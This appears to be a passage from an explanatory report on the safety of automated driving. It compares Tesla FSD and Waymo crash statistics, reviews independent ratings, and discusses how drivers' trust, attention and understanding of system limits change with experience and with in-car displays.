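Tesla makes a better argument when it compares FSD with people driving Teslas themselves, because both groups then have similar cars and the same equipment for recording crashes. The dashboard reports this comparison for four types of road, using only Teslas with active safety features.

| Road | Major collisions per million miles with FSD | Driven manually | Reduction (95% interval) |
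|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Busy urban street | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

Across all roads, cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than those driven manually. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If FSD had covered the same mix of roads as manual drivers, with its crash rate on each type of road unchanged, the reduction would have been 48%. FSD would then look about twice as safe as manual driving, well below the sevenfold or tenfold figures in Tesla's publicity.

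Even this figure may be too favourable. Tesla states that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or how difficult the situation was, all of which could influence when drivers choose to use FSD. If drivers take the wheel themselves in heavy rain, any crashes that follow are counted under manual driving. The FSD group also includes only cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, while the manual group has no such restriction. Tesla describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates.

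Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in North America. That is enough to estimate the collision rate there to within about 7%, so random error is no longer much of a problem. It is less clear which miles these were and what to compare them with.

Tesla's European data set is much smaller. Tesla published results from five countries for 10 April to 26 July 2026, and claimed that FSD was 5.2 times safer than manual driving. According to EVwire, FSD cars had no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres on highways. Manually driven Teslas had 88 in 429.3 million kilometres, and at that rate the FSD cars would have had about nine. On other roads, zecar reports, FSD cars had six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres, and the rate for manual driving was 2.8 times higher. Because there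 were only six collisions, the true ratio on those roads could be anything from about 1.3 to 8. Webull reports a later claim that FSD was 4.1 times safer overall.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for the Netherlands in April. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority collected its own data and also used data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD. Using those models avoids comparing new Teslas with old cars. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's '7 Times Safer' FSD Claim Under Fire* reports that the European Transport Safety Council still wants qualified outside researchers to verify such claims before regulators rely on them.

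### Waymo's figures

Nobody in a Waymo taxi can take over before a crash, so the company's figures describe the system itself. By June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most.

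Adjusting the human benchmark for location makes a large difference. In Waymo's comparison, the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would have been far too low for San Francisco or too high for Phoenix.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
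| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals in charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's results (about 3, 183 and 80), on the assumption that the human rates are exact. The result for serious injuries is the least settled, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

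The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

Waymo raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police don't record. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction without any such correction, so Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on the correction.

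Waymo's researchers wrote many of the papers behind this method, which is a reason for caution. But the papers have passed peer review, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Reuters contrasts Waymo with Tesla, which publishes only summary results and does not seek peer review.

One criticism of Waymo's safety figures is that its cars are often empty, so their crashes look less severe than those of human drivers because there is nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of crashes by driverless cars from several companies happened with nobody on board. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless cars and human drivers in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that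 airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

Vehicle age seems to be a less important objection here. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The data include no appreciable snow, and the comparison with human drivers doesn't adjust for time of day. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have had only about three over the same distance. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober,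 experienced taxi driver can't tell from it how large the difference in safety is.

### An independent check

The strongest outside evidence comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only about 22% of the crashes met this standard.

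Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. The researchers still depended on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports very different results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to analyse. Waymo's own later figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but a resident who saw only one would get a misleading impression.

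The method may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

### What American crash reporting leaves out

The IIHS study gives a crash rate only for Waymo because only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive or how many cars they have. From these reports alone, outsiders can't tell whether a company with ten crashes is very safe or very dangerous.

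The crash reports have other gaps. Jang found that in at least 20 of the 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the company's description didn't mention the airbag. A researcher who relied on the descriptions would have missed some of the most severe cases. Companies also record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of operator, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Filtering the 2021 to 2024 reports for "None" leaves 455 crashes reported by Waymo and one reported by another company.

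Tow records can also mislead. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators often tow a slightly damaged car because it can't resume driving itself. Federal tow records would therefore make driverless crashes look more severe than they were, whereas Tesla's use of tow records exaggerated the danger of human drivers.

On 16 June 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to close some of these gaps. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published, they cite the Reuters findings and ask the agency to make companies disclose:

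- miles driven and the number of vehicles in use
- crash severity, road type and operating conditions
- the data and method behind any public safety claim
- incidents without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus.

The senators also asked whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims, and why it lets Tesla redact crash details. The agency has described its reporting system as an early warning of defects that was never meant for comparing companies. The senators accept that description but argue that it confirms the problem, because companies advertise with safety statistics that the regulator cannot check. Senator Markey had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January, which would make mileage reporting mandatory, according to a press release from his office.

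Tesla has plenty of FSD miles, but researchers would need them broken down by road type, weather and time of day, with matching figures for human drivers, to settle the argument over the system's safety. Waymo says that a lack of such detail about human driving often prevents it from improving its own comparison with human drivers.

### Independent tests and ratings

Independent testers avoid many of these problems by running different cars through the same tests. They also score things a crash rate doesn't measure, such as whether the car keeps its driver attentive.

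Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, grades driver assistance as Entry, Moderate, Good or Very Good. One part of the score covers how much the car helps and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and the other covers what it does in an emergency or if the driver stops responding. Under driver engagement, testers also consider whether the system's name and the maker's publicity give a fair impression of it. A low engagement score limits the credit a car gets for assistance, so technical ability alone can't earn it a high grade. In the first round, in 2020, the Tesla Model 3 was graded Moderate, with scores of 87 out of 100 for assistance, 95 for its emergency backup and only 36 for driver engagement.

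The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates the safeguards in partial automation (Level 2). It checks whether the car monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its alerts escalate, whether it slows down if the driver ignores them, and whether the system works with the seat belt unfastened. In the first ratings, published in March 2024, none of the 14 systems earned a "good". One was "acceptable", two were "marginal" and eleven were "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). The ratings don't measure how well a car drives, so a system that rarely makes mistakes could still rate "poor" if its safeguards are weak.

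Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, combines the two approaches. It scores steering and speed control, ease of use, how well the system keeps the driver engaged, whether it makes clear when it is safe to use, and how it deals with an unresponsive driver. In January 2023 it ranked Ford's BlueCruise first of 12 systems with 84 points out of 100, and Autopilot seventh with 61.

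In 2020, testers from the American motoring organisation AAA drove cars with partial automation for about 4,000 miles on ordinary roads. They recorded a problem every eight miles on average, most often with keeping to the lane. This gives a buyer a realistic idea of how often to expect problems, but not of how often they would lead to a crash.

A 4,000-mile road test is too short to measure how often severe crashes happen. At the rate Tesla reports for FSD, about one major collision in 5.3 million miles, such a test would have less than a 0.1% chance of including one. One driver's own miles are also too few. Test grades also go out of date quickly, because a software update can change a car's steering or alerts the week after a test. Someone buying a car in late 2026 should check which software version the testers used before relying on a score from 2020 or even 2024.

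### Whether figures and ratings change trust

Little research has tested how drivers respond to crash ratios or independent grades. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI advice. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave people predictions from a computer model along with a statement of its accuracy. Those who were told the model was more accurate trusted it more, but the effect shrank once they had seen how it performed. In the income-guessing experiment by Behzad and colleagues, an overall accuracy figure made people follow the AI more often without helping them notice its mistakes.

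If drivers respond similarly, a claim like "10 times safer" would raise their trust on every road and in all weather, including fog, where the system performs badly. The claim might influence new owners most, because they have no experience to compare it with. But neither experiment involved a car, and people may respond differently to a number from a company selling a product than to one from a researcher.

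Good safety figures may also fail to raise trust where they should. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people on how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would use it. Many people considered themselves better drivers than average, so a car that was only safer than the average driver didn't seem good enough to them. The researchers found this belief hard to change. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to all drivers, so someone who feels much safer than most may think it doesn't apply to them.

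## What drivers learn, and fail to learn, from using the system

Drivers see how their car performs on every trip, so experience may well come to outweigh the safety figures and advertising that helped sell it. In a few weeks, a driver can learn how a system behaves on ordinary roads, but far less about its rare, serious failures. Many drivers also pay less attention as they get used to the system.

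### How trust falls and recovers

Trust usually rises while a car drives smoothly, drops when the car visibly fails, and recovers if nothing else goes wrong. Kraus and colleagues found this pattern in two simulator experiments with a Level 3 car. In the first, 31 people travelled 23 miles of motorway while playing Tetris on a tablet. The car overtook other vehicles by itself, and the researchers paused the simulation after each manoeuvre to ask about trust. Halfway along, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the participants, sounding an alert, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

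The second experiment, with 47 people, also varied what participants learned beforehand. Some heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Others learned that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and experienced a malfunction during practice. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale. For the group without a malfunction, the middle columns show ratings from the same points in the drive.

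| Group | Start | Just before malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no malfunction | 4.88 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, little information | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, full information | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

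In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.84 points (0.69 standard deviations) among participants who experienced no malfunction. Among those who did, trust fell by 0.63 points after the malfunction and returned to its previous level by the next rating. This drop and recovery was a large effect (partial eta squared of 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1). By the end, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

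In the second experiment, the dip was significant among people with little information (0.36 on the same scale) but not among those with full information (0.15). These groups had only 11 and 12 members, and a significant dip in only one of them doesn't establish that the groups differed. The fuller briefing also combined an explanation with a rehearsal. The explanation may have mattered more, since trust still dipped in the first experiment, where everyone had rehearsed a malfunction without hearing why it happened. The fuller briefing didn't significantly lower trust at the start.

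Participants also lowered their trust ratings when the car asked them to take over, although a Level 3 car is designed to do this at the limits of its operating conditions. Trust recovered after the first request. After a second request near the end of the first experiment, trust was still falling at the last rating, and the drive ended too soon to show whether it would have recovered.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, looked at behaviour as well as trust ratings. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving took three 15-minute drives in a simulated Level 3 car. They could watch YouTube on a tablet, and they rated their trust aloud eight times per drive. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane markings four times, and participants believed that half their payment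 depended on how well the drive went.

| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Share of looking time spent on the tablet | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

These drivers adjusted their trust and behaviour to the situation, as good temporal specificity requires. But the rain and the drifting occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether rain alone would have made people cautious. On a real road, a car may hold its lane perfectly in fog until it fails to detect a lorry. One Tesla owner interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) became more confident in the car after driving through a severe storm. The owner recalled that the road was barely visible through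 the windscreen, but "the car saw everything and drove perfectly".

On the third drive in Ebinger and colleagues' study, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Trust fell by 31% when the swerves came early in the drive and by 35% when they came late, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the early group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered fully. Participants watched the road more during the swerves, but by the end they were watching it no more than at the start.

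Ebinger and colleagues treat the slow recovery of trust as a problem, because drivers miss the benefits of automation in the meantime, and they suggest helping drivers regain trust faster. That makes sense if the fault has gone, but the participants had no way of knowing that it had. A car that swerves out of its lane twice in 33 kilometres is dangerous, and drivers whose trust returns to its old level within the same trip may have learned too little from the swerves.

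Both research teams also kept people in the car after it failed. An owner frightened by a swerve can leave the system off for good, and then no smooth drives follow to restore trust. The simulator studies may therefore overstate how often owners regain trust.

### Why serious failures are too rare to teach

Suppose serious failures happen at random, at a constant average rate per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then

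e^(−rate × n)

The chance of seeing no failure in n miles falls to 5% when the failure rate per mile multiplied by n is about 3. By this "rule of three", a driver who has gone n miles without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/n. Ten thousand miles without a failure, most of a year's driving for many people, rule out a rate above about 1 in 3,300 miles. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 miles, about 61% of drivers will see no failure in 10,000 miles.

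The result is much weaker for any particular hazard. If only 50 of the 10,000 miles were foggy, the driver can rule out only a failure rate in fog above about 1 in 17 miles. The owner who came through the storm had even less evidence.

An invented example shows what a perfectly rational driver would conclude. Two drivers have different first impressions of the same system. The trusting driver expects one serious failure per 100,000 miles, perhaps because of the system's name, and the wary driver expects one per 1,000. Each is unsure, and their uncertainty takes the form of a gamma distribution with shape 1, a standard choice for an unknown rate. If the starting estimate is 1 in B miles, the rules of probability give this new estimate after n miles:

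(1 + number of failures) / (B + n)

| Experience | Trusting driver's estimate | Wary driver's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 miles, no failure | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10,000 miles, one failure | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 5,500 |

If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000 miles, then after 10,000 miles without a failure the trusting driver still underestimates it by a factor of more than five, while the wary driver overestimates it by a factor of less than two. Their estimates began a hundredfold apart and are still tenfold apart, although neither driver reasoned incorrectly. They would need 98,000 miles without a failure before their estimates came within a factor of two. A single failure wouldn't narrow the relative gap, because it doubles both estimates.

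Drivers can therefore keep their first impressions for years without being stubborn or careless. As this calculation would predict, the AutonoDrive group's confidence barely changed over a 31-mile drive.

Real drivers may also fail to recognise a failure, or may explain it away, as Craig Doty did when he blamed a sharp turn for his car's first encounter with a train. Software updates can also make past experience a poor guide to how the system behaves now. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' interviewees described having to "restart" trust after each update and work out again what the car could do.

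Drivers see many minor errors, such as drifting in the lane, and can learn from them. But knowing exactly how the car handles faded lane markings doesn't help a driver predict whether it can detect a train.

### What new owners learned in six months

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Thirty-seven owners answered the same questions six times over about six months. They judged 20 statements true or false, said how confident they were in each answer, and explained how the car would behave in three pictured situations.

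| Measure | First test | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct answers on its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence, as a share of the maximum | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the owners' confidence rose by clearly more than chance would produce. They knew what the system did almost from the start. Their knowledge of its limits improved slightly, mostly in the first two months, and then levelled off.

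The researchers grouped the owners by their final scores and confidence. The largest group, 12 of the 37, averaged 67% correct, but their confidence was close to 90% of the maximum. Over the six months, their confidence had risen by 18.5 percentage points while their scores had fallen slightly. Sorting by final scores exaggerates such a decline because it puts anyone who happened to do badly on the last test in a low-scoring group, but it doesn't explain why these owners were so confident.

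It is less certain that better knowledge made the owners safer. Twenty-seven of them later drove a simulator in which cruise control failed to respond to a motorcycle, roadworks and a car near the edge of the lane. Their knowledge scores did not predict how fast they reacted. When Carney and colleagues added drivers from an earlier study, some of whom had received extensive training, people with higher scores did react faster in all three situations.

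Drivers learn a system's limits more quickly if they encounter them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023; ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems) describes an experiment in which 16 people new to adaptive cruise control drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. Some met only routine difficulties, such as slow vehicles ahead. Others also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. The first group needed four sessions to reach the understanding that the second group had after one. With so few participants, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but an advantage is plausible because drivers seldom meet rare difficulties on the road. A training course can safely present ten years' worth of them in an afternoon.

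### How attention changes over weeks and months

Drivers learn the system's limits slowly, but their habits can change within a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten people who borrowed a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. According to corrected figures, after a month they were more than three times as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

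Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. Two groups became more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. The third group, which drove a lot on highways, was highly distracted from the start. These drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Reagan and colleagues suggest that they relaxed sooner because they drove so much where the system works well.

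All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. Part of that difference may arise because drivers switch the system on during quiet stretches of highway, when they are also more likely to do other things, such as eat. This is less likely to explain why two of the groups changed over the month.

The same IIHS article describes 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car showed a reminder if it detected no force on the steering wheel, then added louder and more urgent alerts if the driver didn't respond. Drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%.

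Those two figures alone don't show whether drivers were getting better at their job. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, but the researchers also found that drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel around the alerts. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

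Trust is one cause of these habits. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring it and more to a tablet. Convenience may be another cause. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly use partial automation. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver steers were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would leave the steering to the car in situations that most people would find worrying. The lead researcher, Alexandra Mueller, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they then have to switch the system back on. Drivers may therefore leave the steering to the car as much to avoid that annoyance as because they trust it.

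### How better software changed the driver's job

Interviews cover longer periods than these field trials, though they depend on what people remember and admit. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022. The drivers had used Autopilot for more than two years on average, and most also had the early test version of FSD. Forty-six mentioned taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot on, and one claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. Fifteen described letting their minds wander or nodding off. The counts include only people who raised the subject, and 91% of the interviewees were men, so they can't show how common the behaviour is among owners.

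The same people watched the early FSD closely because it made so many mistakes. One had to take over 43 times in an 11-mile round trip. Another estimated giving FSD "200% attention" and Autopilot about 80% of the attention they would normally give to driving. The frequent errors were unpleasant, and 19 interviewees said that FSD made driving more stressful.

Two years later, Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months. Fifteen of them used it for 90% or more of their driving. Several described FSD as less draining and a chance to relax, much as the earlier interviewees had described Autopilot. One reported driving only about a mile of a 600-mile trip by hand. One had fallen asleep on the highway for a few seconds, and another said that on long drives "you could zone out". The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people and both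 included many enthusiasts. Still, the findings fit the earlier hypothetical example in which better software led to more crashes because the driver stopped watching.

Some drivers became attentive again after a surprise. Several of Mukherjee and colleagues' interviewees became more alert after an unexpected manoeuvre, and one said they never fully trusted the system. One of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees started paying attention again after Autopilot ran over something in the road. None of the interviews shows how long this effect lasts, and the simulator results suggest that it may not last long.

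Long use can also weaken people's driving skills. Nineteen of the 103 interviewees in 2022 described losing skill or feeling uncomfortable in an ordinary car. Drivers who lose skill have more reason to let the car drive, but they may also become worse at correcting its mistakes.

### Misunderstanding, lapses and knowing misuse

In September 2026 a motorist in Colorado reported a Tesla on Interstate 70 whose driver and passenger seemed to be asleep. Police couldn't find the car. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. According to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois gave the transport secretary until 30 September to answer five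 questions about Autopilot and FSD.

The videos show that some drivers sleep, or pretend to, but not how often, because nobody knows how many miles were driven. A rise in the number of videos may only mean that more people are filming. People fall asleep in ordinary cars too, but they are less likely to be filmed because the car can leave the road within seconds. In one recent case, Carscoops reported that it was unclear whether the car was running FSD or only Autopilot.

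A video of a sleeping driver doesn't show why the driver was asleep. Some people misunderstand what the system is for. One of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees first used Autopilot on city streets, not realising Tesla had designed it for highways. Better information could have prevented this mistake.

Other drivers know they must stay awake but fail to do so. In *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (Fedore, 2026), Eric Secrist, a Tesla owner in Wyoming who had accidentally dozed off, says the car "sees you dozing off, and it does wake you up". More information about the need to stay awake wouldn't have helped Secrist much. An alert apparently did, although a driver who counts on being woken may be more willing to set out tired.

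Some drivers misuse the system knowingly. Twenty-one of the 103 interviewees talked about driving hands-free beyond what the system allowed, some by hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. Drivers who do that must know that the car requires a hand on the wheel. One driver answered emails on familiar roads, and another found Autopilot useful after "a few too many drinks".

A driver can knowingly break the rule about watching the road and still misjudge the risk. One interviewee admitted that drivers shouldn't look away for minutes at a time but, after almost three years with Autopilot, thought it was safe on a straight, empty road. Those three years are weak evidence about rare failures. Repeating the rule to this driver wouldn't help, but evidence about what the car misses on straight roads might.

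Some bad habits predate automation. The driver who answered emails had previously read an entire newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic. Autopilot might reduce the danger for someone like that. A study that only counted phone use with the system on would miss this.

Forty-eight interviewees had used Autopilot in places or conditions it wasn't designed for. Nordhoff and colleagues attribute this variously to ignorance, curiosity and too much trust. These categories overlap, so we can't tell from the total how many drivers didn't know the system's limits and how many knew them but ignored them.

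### Passengers in driverless taxis

Passengers in a driverless taxi can sleep without misusing it. They are more likely to trust it too little than too much, at least where the service has a good safety record. *NHTSA investigates Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature* (2026), an article in the American trucking magazine Land Line, cites a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which more than 60% of Americans said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles.

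That figure is weak evidence of undertrust, because people use "self-driving" for both driverless taxis and supervised cars. Someone who pictures a Tesla heading for a freight train has a reason to be afraid, but not a reason to avoid Waymo. A question about fear also doesn't measure how safe people think the cars are. People can fear flying while knowing it is safer than driving.

Riding in robotaxis gives passengers very little evidence about how safe they are. Someone who takes two five-mile rides a week travels 520 miles in a year. Their chance of being in an injury crash that year is about 1 in 2,900 at Waymo's reported rate and about 1 in 510 at the rate for human drivers in the same areas. Either way, almost every passenger would go the year without an injury crash. A passenger would need to ride about 800,000 miles without one, or about 1,500 years at this pace, to conclude with 95%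 confidence from experience alone that the robotaxis' rate is lower than the human rate.

Regular passengers will probably come to trust the taxis, because smooth rides raise trust even if they are weak evidence of safety. If Waymo's figures are right, this makes passengers' trust more accurate, but they would also come to trust a taxi that was somewhat more dangerous than a human driver. Passengers may also lose trust in a taxi that behaves awkwardly, such as by stopping for no obvious reason, even if it put no one at risk.

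People who avoid automated vehicles don't get even this much experience. Someone who trusts a system too much keeps using it and may eventually encounter a failure, but someone who is afraid of driverless taxis never takes the ride that might change their mind. Only published figures, friends and news reports could then persuade them.

A survey that found more trust among riders than among non-riders wouldn't prove that riding caused it, since people who already trust the cars are more likely to book one. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after their first rides. They would also need to ask about driverless taxis and supervised cars separately, because a good experience with one could increase trust in the other. For example, someone who has enjoyed riding in Waymos for a year may be a little too relaxed when first using Full Self-Driving, which the driver must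 supervise.

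## How a car can show its limits while driving

Drivers rarely have a serious failure to learn from before one that puts them in danger, so a car could help by showing when it is nearing its limits. Displays and alerts can show whether a system is on, what it has detected, its confidence level and when the driver needs to act. Cars on sale routinely show all of these except confidence levels, which have mostly been shown in research simulators.

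### From a weak sensor to a takeover

When fog washes out a camera's picture, the software has to detect the problem and the car has to alert the driver in time. The driver then has to understand the alert and take over competently.

Detection is probably the hardest step. A program can measure low contrast or a blocked lens, but it can't count the objects it has missed. If the camera never picks up a lorry, the program treats that space as empty road. Object-recognition software usually gives a confidence score to each object it finds, but not to those it misses, and it can give a high score to a wrong identification when an object is unlike its training data.

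Designers have to choose how much evidence of trouble a car needs before it alerts the driver. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the alert. The form of the alert also matters, because drivers looking at the road can easily miss a silent yellow message like the one Tesla substituted for its red, chiming alert.

A driver who notices an alert may still misread it. Some Level 2 systems stop steering but keep controlling the speed, so the car can feel as if it is still driving itself. A driver can also put both hands on the wheel before working out what the traffic is doing. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* points out that looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car develop at different rates, so first touching the wheel does not fully show that a driver is ready.

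Suppose, for illustration, that four steps each succeed nine times in ten, independently of one another: the car detects a problem, it alerts the driver, the driver understands the alert, and the driver takes over. The whole sequence then works about 66% of the time. A display that every driver understood perfectly would raise this only to about 73%. A driver who is already watching the road can brake without waiting for an alert.

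### Reading a Mercedes display

IIHS tested how well people understand an ordinary display, the one in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with the Level 2 system Drive Pilot. A car icon is green when the system detects a vehicle ahead and grey otherwise. A steering-wheel icon is green while the car is steering and grey when road conditions have deactivated lane centring, sometimes with a brief yellow flash in between.

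Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. They said whether adaptive cruise control and lane centring were working and, if not, why. Half had first received a brief introduction to the icons.

Almost everyone could tell when cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle. Most people, trained or not, struggled when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect. Most untrained people also had trouble recognising that lane centring was inactive. Many trained people did recognise this, but they often couldn't explain why it had stopped.

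The training seems to have taught people where to look. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface*, the paper behind the IIHS article, that people recognised a system's status better when they used the right part of the display. Knowing where to look helps when an icon changes colour. But when the system hasn't yet detected a vehicle, the display doesn't change, so the driver has to notice that a vehicle on the road is missing from the screen.

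The volunteers knew that the researchers would ask about the display, and they didn't have to drive, so drivers on a real road would probably miss more. However, owners have months to learn the icons and can also feel the steering go slack. IIHS suggests audible alerts or more obvious visual ones, but notes that drivers often find sounds annoying.

### Showing how confident the car is

In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, seven bars in the instrument cluster showed the car's level of confidence in its own driving. The bars made drivers trust the car less but look away from the road more, perhaps because they used the bars to judge when it was safe to do so. Dividing attention this way is efficient, but it works only if the bars drop before the car gets into trouble.

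*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* describes a simulator experiment in which a symbol appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had more time left before a potential collision. They were also more aware that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more than drivers without the symbol did. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because a good display should lower some people's trust and raise other people's.

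Displays can also reduce needless interventions. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that drivers in complex city traffic switched the automation off less often when the car showed how it interpreted the situation, and that they were no slower to take over. A driver who can see that the car has detected a cyclist has less reason to step in.

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the most elaborate designs. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a simulated Level 2 system in three sessions, a week apart. One group had a basic display showing which functions were on. The other also had a cloud symbol that turned yellow as the system approached a limit, then grew and turned red when it was about to reach it. Text gave the cause and what to do, such as slowing to 85 km/h for a sharp bend. When the system suspended operation,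 the driver heard falling notes and felt three jerks in the steering wheel.

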